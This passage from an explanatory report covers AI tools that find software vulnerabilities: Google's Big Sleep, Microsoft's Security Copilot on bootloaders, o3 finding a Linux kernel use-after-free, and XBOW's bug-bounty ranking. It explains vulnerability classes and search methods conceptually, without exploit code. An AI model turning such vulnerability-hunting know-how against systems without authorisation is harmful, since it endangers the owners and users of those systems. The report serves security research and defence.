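Walker called the flaw critical, but Google's own advisory rated it high, and the score Google submitted to the CVE catalogue, 7.2, was also in the high range. The advisory warned that exploitation could lead to remote code execution. In *CVE-2025-6965*, the Linux company Red Hat explains that it rated the flaw "Important rather than Critical" because an attacker would need to submit complicated SQL queries and Red Hat knew of no evidence that the flaw had let anyone run code.

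SQLite's developers go further and argue that most CVEs for their software barely matter, because applications normally write their own queries and an outsider who can run arbitrary SQL has already got past a more important defence. That argument is sound for most users, but it is less reassuring when an attacker has already found a way to submit queries. If Google's account is right, somebody thought this flaw was worth using. The developers describe it as a read beyond the end of an array and do not mention the out-of-bounds write in Google's advisory.

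### Twenty reports in August 2025

Both SQLite searches began with a substantial hint from people. Google's next announcement, in August 2025, described something closer to a mass search. Heather Adkins, the company's vice president of security, said it had reported the "first 20 vulnerabilities" found with Big Sleep, a count that evidently left out the earlier SQLite bugs.

TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* named the video library FFmpeg and the image converter ImageMagick among the affected projects. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* named others, including the Redis database, a set of printer filters and a small JavaScript engine. The agent found and reproduced the bugs without human intervention during a large-scale run. Their impact ratings ranged from low to high.

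"Without human intervention" applied only to those two steps. Despite its headline, Open Source For You's *Without Human Input, Google's Big Sleep Finds 20 Open Source Vulnerabilities* reported that a human analyst checked the reports before Google sent them. The coverage did not include the number of reports the analyst rejected.

Readers could not judge the 20 flaws at the time because the maintainers had not yet fixed them. Google could still announce them under Project Zero's Reporting Transparency policy, which it had begun testing in July. Willis (2025) explained that the team would disclose a flaw's existence within about a week of reporting it, and that Big Sleep would follow the same rules with its own public issue tracker. The aim was to alert companies that build the affected software into their products.

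The reports added to maintainers' already long queue of issues. Before the release of FFmpeg 8.0, Michael, one of the project's developers, counted 57 open issues from OSS-Fuzz in *fuzzer and security issues*, 17 of them security vulnerabilities. FFmpeg was also receiving "fully AI" reports from Big Sleep, and the steady stream of security issues was one reason the release was late. Most of these issues evidently came from ordinary fuzzing.

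Big Sleep later found a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for a LucasArts video format, which affected the first 10 to 20 frames of the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. FFmpeg's maintainers called the report "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, and questioned whether a company as large as Google should send volunteers security bugs without also sending fixes. The bug was real, but the maintainers objected to spending their time on such an obscure format.

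### Big Sleep in Chrome

Google also ran Big Sleep on its own software, and during 2025 the agent found bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and graphics code, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). By July 2026, Chrome's developers were running Big Sleep and CodeMender, Google's patching agent, on new code changes every 24 hours. In May 2026 alone, these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, at least one of them critical. Google did not say how many of these Big Sleep had found.

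According to the same announcement, Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. That total covers bugs from every source, not just Big Sleep. It includes reports from outside researchers, which had risen sharply by March, and bugs found by a newer system that the Chrome team built around Gemini in early 2026 to search more of the browser's code with fewer false positives. The newer system, not Big Sleep, found a flaw more than 13 years old that could let a compromised web page process trick the browser into reading local files.

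Experts still matter in these larger searches. In *The 4 lessons that guided AI Threat Defense*, Betz (2026) reported that Google got its best results by combining an expert on the product, a good model and a good harness (the software that gives a model its tools and checks its work). If a company could have only two, Betz recommended the expert and the harness, because a weaker model with both would beat the best model without them. Betz was introducing a Google security product, but the advice fits Google's experience with Naptime, where the same model did far better once it had tools.

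The daily checks in Chrome use the approach that worked on SQLite in 2024, which is to examine recent changes and find flaws before the code is released. This is probably the most useful time to find a flaw, since no user has to install a patch. Flaws found this early also stay out of the usual statistics, because Google commits to publishing every security bug that reaches the stable version of Chrome, but not those it catches earlier.

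## Experts with general-purpose models: bootloaders and the Linux kernel, spring 2025

Google used a large team and a purpose-built agent for its Big Sleep finds. In spring 2025, two accounts described what security experts could do with AI products already on sale. In March, Microsoft explained how its researchers had used Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff, while finding 20 flaws in three bootloaders. In May, Heelan (2025) reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* that OpenAI's o3 model had found a new flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Heelan, an experienced vulnerability researcher, gave the model no tools and ran it 100 times on the same code. He also published how often it failed, which few other announcements include.

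### Why bootloader flaws matter

A bootloader is the program that starts the operating system when a computer turns on. GRUB2 is common on Linux machines, and U-Boot and Barebox are common in embedded devices. Because the bootloader runs first, an attacker who controls it can tamper with the operating system before any of the system's defences are active. Malware at this level can remain even after someone reinstalls the operating system or replaces the hard drive.

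Secure Boot exists to prevent this. The computer's firmware, its built-in startup software, refuses to run a bootloader that lacks a valid digital signature, and the bootloader then checks the operating system in the same way. Linux machines usually have a small program between the firmware and GRUB2, called a shim, which is signed by Microsoft and checks GRUB2.

A valid signature shows that a trusted party approved the program, but the program may still have bugs. If GRUB2 mishandles a malicious disk, the attacker's code can run inside software that has already passed the check. GRUB2 is a promising place to look for such bugs because it is written in C, which does little to prevent memory errors, and it reads many filesystems, image formats, fonts and network protocols. It also runs without the protections operating systems give ordinary programs, such as loading code at unpredictable addresses,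 so memory-safety bugs in it are easier to exploit.

### From one overflow to 20 flaws

Microsoft's researchers began by asking Copilot which parts of a bootloader were most likely to contain vulnerabilities. Its answer was network code, filesystems and cryptographic signatures. An expert could have produced much the same list from GRUB2's history, which includes network flaws from 2022 and a filesystem flaw from 2023. The researchers themselves chose filesystems from the list, because they were already examining the network code and the firmware handles most of the cryptography.

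Microsoft's researchers then asked Copilot to find every potential security issue in the code for one filesystem and to judge whether an attacker could exploit each one. It returned several, so they asked for the five most pressing and reviewed those by hand. Three were false positives, one was real but not exploitable, and one was an exploitable integer overflow. Microsoft did not say how many issues were on the full list, which may have been less accurate than the top five.

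In an integer overflow, a number too large for its format wraps round to a wrong value, as in Google's second SQLite bug. Microsoft's worked example is in GRUB2's code for JFS, one of the filesystems GRUB2 supports. A symbolic link in JFS is a file that contains only the path to another file, and the disk records the length of that path. GRUB2 reads the length, adds 1 and sets aside that much memory. If the recorded length is the largest number that 64 bits can hold, adding 1 gives 0. GRUB2 then sets aside no usable space but still copies data there, overwriting other memory. The photo viewer's caption bug did similar damage, but GRUB2 miscalculated the space it needed, while the photo viewer did not calculate it at all.

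Microsoft says the first filesystem was JFFS2, but none of the 11 GRUB2 flaws it lists is in JFFS2 code, so it may have meant JFS.

The researchers next used variant analysis, as in Google's first SQLite search, to look for code that repeated the first overflow's pattern. Copilot found similar code in other GRUB2 files. The researchers assumed that it would miss some cases, so they also reviewed GRUB2 thoroughly themselves and confirmed several more vulnerabilities. GRUB2's developers already knew about this kind of mistake and had written safe functions for addition and multiplication, but they had not used them everywhere, so the researchers were partly looking for places that an earlier clean-up had missed.

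Open-source projects often copy filesystem code from each other, and the researchers suspected the bugs had spread this way. They asked Copilot to find code on GitHub that resembled GRUB2's. Most of the early results were modified copies of GRUB2, so they refined the search and checked the results by hand until they found U-Boot and Barebox.

| Bootloader | Flaws | Location |
|---|---|---|
| GRUB2 | 11 | Eight in filesystem code, two in commands, one in cryptographic code |
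| U-Boot | 4 | Three in SquashFS code, one in EroFS code |
| Barebox | 5 | Four in filesystem code, one in persistent storage |

Six of GRUB2's eight filesystem flaws are integer overflows that occur when calculating how much memory to set aside, and four of those six involve symbolic links. Four of the nine flaws in the other two projects also involve symbolic links. But SquashFS is the only filesystem on GRUB2's list that also appears on either of the others, so the researchers evidently did more than match copied bugs one by one. Microsoft describes this stage only as "further investigation", so it is unclear how much of it Copilot did.

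### Copilot's share of the work

Press coverage gave Copilot more credit than Microsoft did. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Using AI to Uncover Critical Bootloader Vulnerabilities* reported that Microsoft had used the tool to discover 20 critical flaws. Microsoft's account includes no severity scores and lists Copilot as one of four methods, along with manual review, static analysis with tools such as CodeQL, and fuzzing with AFL++. Microsoft did not say which method found which flaw.

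People or conventional tools probably found three of the GRUB2 flaws, which don't fit the account of the Copilot search. One is in a cryptographic comparison whose running time can reveal information about the data it compares. Another is an overflow in the command that reads a line from the keyboard. The third is a command for viewing memory that the developers had left enabled in production, although they had disabled similar ones. None of these is in filesystem code, and the cryptographic flaw closely resembles one that Microsoft had previously found in Netgear routers. The account clearly traces only the first integer overflow to a Copilot prompt, and a person had to separate that flaw from four dead ends.

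Microsoft estimated that Copilot had saved the team about a week of manual review. It did not explain how it reached this figure or say how long the whole project took, and the post also promotes Copilot to customers. The estimate is still believable, because checking five specific claims about a filesystem should take much less time than reading all of its code, even if only one proves useful.

AI did not noticeably shorten the work that followed. Microsoft's researchers helped write the GRUB2 fixes, which the maintainers released on 18 February 2025. U-Boot and Barebox released theirs a day later. Because an attacker could still install an old copy of GRUB2 with a valid signature, the maintainers also had to mark the vulnerable versions so that the shim would reject them, and work with manufacturers to update the firmware's lists of banned software. A mistake in such an update can leave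 a computer unable to start. The danger was smaller for U-Boot and Barebox, since an attacker would probably need physical access to the device.

### Two connections and one user object

Heelan examined ksmbd, a file server that runs inside the Linux kernel and uses SMB, the protocol Windows computers use to share files. Heelan builds security tools based on language models and had started reading ksmbd's code to take a break from them. It was a sensible place to look for flaws because remote clients send data straight to code with full control of the machine. In January, Doyensec's *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025) had described three ksmbd flaws that an attacker could exploit before logging in.

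When a client logs in, ksmbd creates a session with a user object that records who the user is. SMB allows a client to attach a second connection to the same session, so the kernel may be handling requests from both at once. The flaw that o3 found, CVE-2025-37899, is a use-after-free that occurs when one connection logs off while the other is still working. The logoff code waits for requests on its own connection to finish, then frees the user object without waiting for requests on the other connection. If one of those requests then uses the object, it reads memory that the kernel may already be using for something else.

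Programmers often prevent such bugs by counting how many parts of a program are using an object, called a reference count, and freeing the object only when the count reaches zero. The kernel kept a count for the session but not for the user object attached to it. Neither piece of code looks obviously wrong on its own. To see the problem, a reader has to know that two connections can share a session and then imagine them running at the same time. Heelan believed this was the first publicly discussed case of a language model finding a flaw of that kind.

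According to o3's report, the flaw could let an attacker run code in the kernel, or only crash it if the timing differed slightly. Heelan's post contains no exploit, so the possibility of running code remains o3's assessment. The kernel's developers accepted that the flaw was real. OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the public record from 20 May, links to five patches, and Linuxiac's *ChatGPT’s o3 Model Found Remote Zeroday in Linux Kernel Code* reported that they covered every kernel branch still under maintenance. A year later, the flaw still had no official severity score, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) showed in mid-2026 that it had not yet been analysed for the US government's database.

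### A benchmark that turned up a new bug

Heelan came across this flaw while testing whether o3 could rediscover one he had already found by hand, CVE-2025-37778, in ksmbd's support for Kerberos, a network login system. As NVD's *CVE-2025-37778 Detail* explains, the login code frees the user object and calls another function to create a new one, but that function can return without doing so. Later code then uses the freed object. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025) lists a score of 7.8 for an attacker who already has access to the machine, whereas Heelan describes the flaw as part of the kernel's remote attack surface.

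Heelan considered this a fair test of moderate difficulty. The model would have to work out how to make ksmbd free the object, how to stop it creating a replacement, and which code might use the freed one afterwards. He thought he could explain the whole path to a colleague in ten minutes.

Heelan wanted to imitate an automated tool, so he chose the code to give o3 by a rule that such a tool could follow, rather than supplying only the faulty function. He started with the code that handles session setup and included every function it called, up to three calls deep. He added the code that receives a request, interprets it and closes the connection, because the prompt would otherwise not have shown how ksmbd prepared its data. This came to about 3,300 lines. The rule was not entirely neutral, since Heelan chose a depth of three because that much code was needed to understand the bug. A tool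 searching for an unknown bug would have no such basis for setting the depth.

In the prompt, Heelan described ksmbd and the attacks it should withstand, and told o3 to look specifically for use-after-free flaws. He also urged the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He had not tested whether this wording helped and called it "equivalent to me saying a prayer".

In 100 runs with this prompt, o3 found the Kerberos flaw 8 times. It reported no bug in 66 runs, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. These figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off or some runs fell into two groups. When he ran the same test on two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

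Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands at once, about 12,000 lines. The model found the Kerberos flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. While reading the output of the other runs, Heelan came across a report of a similar but unfamiliar flaw in the logoff code. The earlier, smaller selection covered session setup, so it probably did not include the logoff code.

Heelan did not say how many of the 100 runs reported the new flaw. Willison, who wrote the command-line tool that Heelan used to query o3, wrote in a summary of Heelan's post that one did. Heelan's wording, "a report", is consistent with that.

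### How many runs it takes

A model that finds a bug in 8% of runs may sound nearly useless, but it can be run again. If each run has the same independent chance *p* of finding the bug, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the chance of missing every time must be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 8%, this works out at 36 runs. At 1%, it takes 299.

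| Model | Lines of code | Runs that found the Kerberos flaw, out of 100 | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 | 8 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 | 3 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 | 0 | Unknown |
| o3 | 12,000 | 1 | 299 |

Starting another run is easy, but someone has to read the reports. At the rates in Heelan's first test, 36 runs would produce about 3 correct reports and 10 false alarms, and the rest would report nothing. An expert could review those 13 reports in about a day.

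The signal-to-noise ratio is much worse for the larger selection. Heelan estimated it at about 1 to 50. He did not explain the calculation, but if he meant 50 bad reports for every good one, 299 runs would produce about 3 correct reports of the Kerberos flaw and 150 false ones. At ten minutes each, rejecting the false reports would take 25 hours. Ten minutes is probably optimistic for a bug that depends on timing, because the reader has to check whether anything elsewhere in the code prevents the two connections from interfering with each other.

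These rates are rough estimates. Eight hits in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3.5% to 15%, which would put the number of runs needed between roughly 20 and 85. With one hit in 100, the number needed could be anywhere from 54 to more than 10,000. The comparison between models is uncertain for the same reason. Heelan described o3 as two to three times better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on this test, but two equally good models would show a gap of at least 8 hits to 3 about one time in five. Claude Sonnet 3.5 may also have had some chance of success, since a model with a 3% success rate would get no hits in 100 runs about one time in 20.

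Luck probably played a part in the discovery too. If o3 had a 1% chance of reporting the logoff flaw in each run, there was a 37% chance that all 100 runs would miss it. In that case, Heelan would have published a benchmark result without a zero-day.

In a real search, nobody knows *p* in advance. A researcher who has done 36 runs and found nothing can't tell whether the code is sound or contains a bug that the model finds once in 300 runs. More runs also don't help with a bug that the model can't detect, because the formula applies only if every run has some chance of success.

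Heelan proposed automating the work of filtering out false alarms. Replying to a reader, he suggested thinking of a language model as something like a fuzzer, which also produces mostly useless output. If another program can check each result, it doesn't matter much that 99% are nonsense. Big Sleep's controller did this by accepting a report only if the program crashed, but Heelan checked the results of his own experiment himself.

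### What Heelan brought to the search

Heelan chose the target, the type of flaw and the sections of code, and wrote the background notes. This narrowed the search from the whole kernel, with its tens of millions of lines, to one type of flaw in 12,000 lines. He did not tell o3 about the Kerberos flaw, so the model was not doing variant analysis in the usual sense. But both flaws involve freeing the same user object too early, so a test built around the first was well suited to revealing the second.

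One reader made a similar objection in the comments, arguing that the new flaw's resemblance to the one in the test was unsurprising and that, strictly speaking, Heelan had discovered it himself while sorting through the model's output. The first point is fair, but the second understates what was in o3's report, which identified the two connections, the missing reference count and the order of events that would cause the failure. OpenAI's model had to work this out from reading alone, whereas Big Sleep explained its SQLite bug clearly only after the program had crashed. o3 deserves more credit for finding its bug than Google's harness-writing model does for finding the OpenSSL one.

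The report was useful only because Heelan could recognise that it was correct. He had been auditing ksmbd for some time and had used shared sessions to trigger an earlier flaw. A reader without that experience might easily have dismissed the report as another false alarm, particularly as there was no crash to confirm it.

Even so, Heelan learned from o3's report that his own proposed fix for the Kerberos flaw was inadequate. He had suggested clearing the pointer (the stored address of the user object) immediately after freeing the object, so that later code could detect that it was gone. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because a second connection could use the object in the brief gap between the two steps. Heelan knew about shared sessions but had not thought of them when he wrote the fix. Red Hat's *Bug 2367536 (CVE-2025-37924)* (2025) records a further repair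 to the Kerberos code for this reason, published on the same day as the logoff flaw.

Heelan then reread o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw. Some included the same inadequate fix, but others included a warning that it would not work. In theory, he would have written a better patch with o3's help than he did alone, but he admitted that he might not have read each report carefully enough to notice the warning, given how many reports were wrong.

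Heelan concluded that expert researchers were not about to lose their jobs to models like o3 but could become much more productive with them. He considered language models closer to a human code reviewer than any earlier technique, including fuzzing, and thought o3 was the first to be right often enough to be worth the effort on real problems. His results support that fairly well for someone with his skills. He also wrote that o3 had a "reasonable chance" of solving, or helping to solve, a problem that fits in fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The evidence for this is weaker, because the model found his chosen bug in only 8% of runs when given a third of that much code and in 1% when given slightly more than 10,000 lines.

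### Newer models on similar tests

Heelan said he planned to test o3 on his other ksmbd bugs and to try more recent models. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Kerberos test with newer models. The closest equivalents are experiments from spring 2026 on other known flaws, several of which Anthropic had publicised as discoveries by its Claude Mythos model.

*Needles and haystacks*, from the security company Semgrep, tested each model eight times on a whole file from the FreeBSD operating system that contained a known flaw. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified the faulty function in seven runs, though only after reporting something incorrect. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found it in two runs and missed it completely in six, but came closer to describing the full bug. If those rates held, the formula would give 2 runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11 for GPT-5.4, compared with 36 for o3 on Heelan's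 easier test. The bugs are different, so this is only a loose indication of progress.

Results also depend on the setup. Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models* reported that both models reproduced the same FreeBSD flaw, and that both identified a flaw in the encryption library Botan in all three runs. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Neither model fully identified the flaws in the video library FFmpeg or the encryption library wolfSSL.

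Three successes in three runs suggest a far higher success rate than o3's, probably above 35%. Three failures would be much less informative, because a model with o3's 8% success rate would find nothing in three runs 78% of the time. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) also used three runs per task. These tests share another weakness with Heelan's, since the testers knew where the bug was and chose the file accordingly.

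Searches of ksmbd have continued to find flaws. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found one that an attacker could reach before logging in, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV* (2026). Anthropic sent the kernel's developers a patch with its report, and a fix written by the same Anthropic reporter went into the kernel a week later. A team of AI agents described in *getting llms drunk to find remote linux kernel oob writes* found two more flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found them faster than a small open model did.

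Flaws that depend on timing still take a lot of expert work. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reported in October that fuzzing and other methods assisted by language models had produced about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, with more than 20 CVEs assigned so far. One of these was a timing bug in the kernel's networking code. The fuzzer's crash report showed a use-after-free but gave no reliable way to repeat the crash and no obvious cause. A human expert had to study the code and use an unrelated part of the kernel to control the timing before the team could show the flaw was exploitable.

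## An AI system at the top of a bug bounty leaderboard, summer 2025

Microsoft's researchers and Heelan had the source code of the programs they searched, but in 2025 a startup called XBOW tried its AI system on live websites without seeing their code. The websites' owners judged the results. In June the system reached first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, a large bug bounty platform. The ranking is good evidence that companies accepted many of the system's reports, but weak evidence that the flaws were serious or hard to find.

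### How HackerOne's ranking works

A company that joins HackerOne publishes a policy stating which of its systems outsiders may test (the scope) and what it will pay. The outsiders, whom the platform calls hackers, send in reports, and the company decides whether to accept each one. HackerOne then passes on any payment (HackerOne, 2026). Some companies instead run a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP), which takes reports but pays nothing. Private programmes are open only to hackers the company invites.

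Hackers also earn reputation points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, they gain 7 points when a company accepts a report to its bounty programme. A bounty adds 10 to 50 more, depending on how large it is by that programme's standards. An "informative" report, roughly one that is true but needs no action, doesn't change their points. They lose 5 points if the company rejects a report as "not applicable", unless they close it first.

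Under these rules, a hacker can do well by finding many small flaws. Four accepted reports with small bounties earn 68 points, more than the 57 for one report with a top bounty. A high score also makes a hacker eligible for invitations to private programmes, where presumably fewer people compete for the same bugs.

XBOW placed first in HackerOne's US ranking by reputation. Country rankings order accounts by the points they gained over a quarter, a year or all time, and include only accounts that have selected that country in their profile, according to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*. XBOW did not name the period, but it said it had no backlog of reports from previous quarters, which suggests a quarterly ranking. HackerOne's *90-day leaderboard* describes a separate ranking that multiplies reputation by measures of accuracy and severity, so volume counts for less there.

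### What happened to XBOW's reports

XBOW first tested its system on practice puzzles and open-source web applications. In February 2025 the system ranked 11th in the US, with 65 reports since September, according to a statement Prins quotes in *Welcome, Hackbots*. Four months later, XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* announced that it had reached first place and put the total at nearly 1,060 reports. In August, Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter.

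XBOW published a breakdown of its reports, including those that companies rejected. The categories add up to 1,044, slightly less than the stated total.

| Status | Meaning | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The company fixed the flaw | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | The company accepted the report but had not resolved it | 303 | 29% |
| New or pending | No decision yet | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate | The same flaw was already on file | 208 | 20% |
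| Informative | No action needed | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | Invalid or outside the programme's rules | 36 | 3% |

Counting resolved and triaged reports as accepted, and leaving out those still awaiting a decision, gives an acceptance rate of 49% (433 of 886). Counting only resolved reports gives 12% (130 of 1,044), which is too harsh because a hacker cannot control how fast a company fixes its website. Adding duplicates to the 49% figure, as real flaws that someone else reported first, would raise it to 72%, but the companies learned nothing new from those reports, and some may have duplicated invalid reports.

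The 49% figure is the fairest of these, though it could still fall. XBOW said most of the triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs) that acknowledged the problem but took no further action.

HackerOne's statistics are similar. The company's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* counted more than 1,100 reports from AI hacking tools, which it calls "hackbots", in its 2025 reporting period. Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) reported that 49% of them were valid. XBOW probably sent a large part of those reports, so the similar figures are not independent confirmation.

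Other statements in XBOW's announcement do not fit its figures. XBOW claimed that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, although they had marked 209 as informative. The company also referred to "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", while NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* put the number of reported vulnerabilities at 285.

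The severity figures also need care, because they describe the reports XBOW submitted, and the mix among confirmed flaws could be quite different. For the 90 days before the announcement, XBOW listed 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low issues, a total of 885, of which about a third were high or critical. Only 799 reports in the whole record were accepted, undecided or duplicates, so the 885 must include dozens that ended up as informative or not applicable.

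### Targets, tests and validators

HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of possible targets, more than XBOW could test. The company used language models and some manual work to turn programme policies into a database of permitted websites. This did not always work, and one programme removed XBOW because its rules did not allow automatic scanners.

XBOW then scored each site on factors such as login forms, its technology, the number of pages and functions the system could reach, and whether a firewall protected it. Large companies often run many near-identical copies of a site for testing. To avoid attacking the same code repeatedly, XBOW compared the sites' text and screenshots and grouped those that matched.

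Staff gave the agent a web address and sometimes login details, and it then worked alone. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reported that each task had a time budget. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers treated that as a sign the system needed adjusting.

When the agent flagged a possible flaw, a "validator" checked it. For example, to confirm a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker use a website to run code in a visitor's browser, XBOW's validator opened the page in a real browser and checked whether the test code had run. Heelan had proposed similar checks for o3's output. Some validators used a language model, although XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt has argued for checks that don't, on the grounds that a model's output is not reliable enough to confirm a flaw.

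XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. Yet companies had marked 209 reports as informative, or 24% of those no longer awaiting a decision. Both figures can be right, because a validator can establish that the code ran but not whether the company cares about the flaw. XBOW said many of the informative reports went to programmes that exclude certain types of flaw or flaws in other firms' software. A careful human hacker would have checked for those exclusions before submitting a report.

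XBOW's security team reviewed every finding before sending it, because HackerOne required this of all hackbot operators. People also built the target-selection system, corrected its reading of the policies and tuned the agent. XBOW's claim that the system needs "no human input" is accurate only from when it receives a web address to when it produces a candidate. XBOW did not report how many candidates the validators or the reviewers rejected, so the 49% is the success rate of the system and its reviewers together.

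The people behind a newer hackbot had a similar experience. According to a July summary of their account (PentesterLab, 2026), most of the work was outside the model, such as choosing targets, staying logged in and checking results.

### A flaw in Palo Alto Networks' VPN

In its announcement, XBOW named one flaw it had found. It was in GlobalProtect, software from the security company Palo Alto Networks that lets employees connect to their employer's network remotely. XBOW said the flaw affected more than 2,000 hosts but did not mention its severity.

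Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS* describes the GlobalProtect flaw as reflected cross-site scripting, in which a website copies part of a link into the page it sends back without first making that text harmless. If an attacker hides code in the link and a logged-in user clicks it, the user's browser runs the code as though it came from the GlobalProtect site. The main danger is a convincing fake login prompt that steals the user's password. The attacker can't change the site itself or shut it down.

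Palo Alto Networks rated the flaw low severity, at 2.0 out of 10, but medium, at 5.5, for customers who had enabled Clientless VPN. The base scores, which don't account for the fact that only a proof of concept existed, were 5.1 and 6.9. The company knew of no attacks using the flaw and credited XBOW with discovering and reporting it.

The vendor confirmed this previously unknown flaw in a widely used security product. A validator can easily check this kind of flaw, and the flaw's modest rating fits the complaints that other security experts made about XBOW's record.

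### Objections and replies

Critics argued that XBOW had won on volume. Amélie Koran, a security specialist who has worked for Walmart and the US government, looked at its HackerOne profile and called the finds "surface material". Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, thought the finds were all easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. HackerOne's co-founder, Michiel Prins, agreed that such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He put XBOW's score at about 17, apparently on HackerOne's scale of 1 to 50 for a bug's impact.

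De Moor rejected this description and promised examples of more complex bugs. XBOW's figures partly support him, since 54 critical reports in 90 days would be a lot for most hackers. But the mix of reports seems to have changed as the system scaled up. XBOW described 20 of the 65 reports it had sent by February as critical, or 31%. The share was 6% among the 885 reports from spring 2025.

The critics believed XBOW would miss flaws in business logic, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. Every step of an abusive refund may work exactly as programmed, so a tester has to know what the company intended, which no browser-based validator can check.

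The comparison with individuals was also unfair because XBOW had investors and a staff of specialists. De Moor acknowledged that the system's bounties did not cover its running costs, and a person who lives on bounties could not compete at a loss for long.

HackerOne accepted this objection. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins promised to separate individuals from companies. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* then announced a leaderboard with one view for individuals and another for "collectives". In August XBOW said it had answered its question of whether an AI could match human hackers, so it would stop trying to climb the ranking and concentrate on testing customers' software before release. Given how the points work, the result shows only that a company with an AI system could collect more of them than anyone else in a quarter.

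Outsiders can't easily settle the argument about depth, because they can't read most of the reports. XBOW worked in both public and private programmes. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* forbids hackers to reveal that a private programme exists, and hackers need a company's approval to publish details of any report, even a rejected one. XBOW promised a series of posts about its favourite finds, but those would not be a fair sample of the 1,044 reports. Still, the record has one advantage over most announcements of AI finds, because the companies that received the reports decided which to accept and had no obvious reason to flatter XBOW.

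### AI on bounty platforms in 2026

Other companies have since reported similar rankings. Shinobi, which makes an AI testing tool, said it was first on HackerOne's business leaderboard on 10 August 2026. FireCompass reported third place among US businesses for the previous quarter, at a cost of about $5,000 a month. If that is right, a high rank costs much less than it did when XBOW was losing money on it.

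However, these places are not comparable with XBOW's in June 2025, because the leaderboard no longer ranks businesses alongside individuals by default. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts*, company accounts have a "Business" label, and the leaderboard shows only individuals unless the user changes the setting. AI agents have no separate category. A business near the top may rely mostly on human testers, and an individual may rely mostly on AI.

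Many individuals evidently use AI. Wordfence, a security company that pays bounties for flaws in WordPress software, began asking researchers about their AI use in late November 2025. The share of reports involving AI rose from 16% at first to about 66% by spring 2026, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). The researchers reported their own AI use, and "some form of AI" could mean anything from polishing a sentence to finding the bug.

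HackerOne still prohibits full autonomy. In February 2025 Prins wrote that hackbots must not operate fully autonomously "yet". The current code of conduct has the same rule without the "yet". Anyone who submits large numbers of unverified reports gets a final warning, then a 12-month ban, then a permanent one. HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) also require companies to identify themselves as companies and bar them from training AI models on data obtained through the platform. XBOW had mentioned collecting records of its work there to improve its models, and it is unclear whether the new terms would allow this.

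Individual programmes can be stricter. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of another AI testing tool, searched the policies of 590 programmes for words about automation. It classified 131 as banning automated tools, 198 as discouraging them, 259 as not mentioning them and only 2 as expressly allowing them. A keyword search will misread some policies, but clear permission still appears to be rare.

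Lee (2026) wrote in *Navigating the AI Wave* that AI-driven reports began arriving in large numbers in February 2026 and that HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter than a year earlier. HackerOne now requires proof of identity from anyone reporting to a paid programme. The open-source project curl had already decided to end its bounty programme because of poor AI-generated reports.

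Bounties have grown more slowly. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026. The average report therefore probably earns less than before. Sprague expects routine bugs to lose value as automated tools make them easier to find. In HackerOne's latest survey, 72% of researchers named business logic as their fastest-growing category of flaw.

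HackerOne's own AI agents now handle close to half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and invalid claims. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions. If a researcher comments on a report that an agent has closed, a person reviews it.

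## Real flaws found in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2024 to 2025

XBOW's staff tuned their system and reviewed its reports, but in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, nobody could help the systems once a run had begun, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The systems had to find flaws in open-source software, prove them and patch them. Organisers planted artificial flaws for them to find, so the real ones were mostly a by-product. DARPA counted one real flaw in the August 2024 semifinal and 18 in the August 2025 final.

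### How the contest worked

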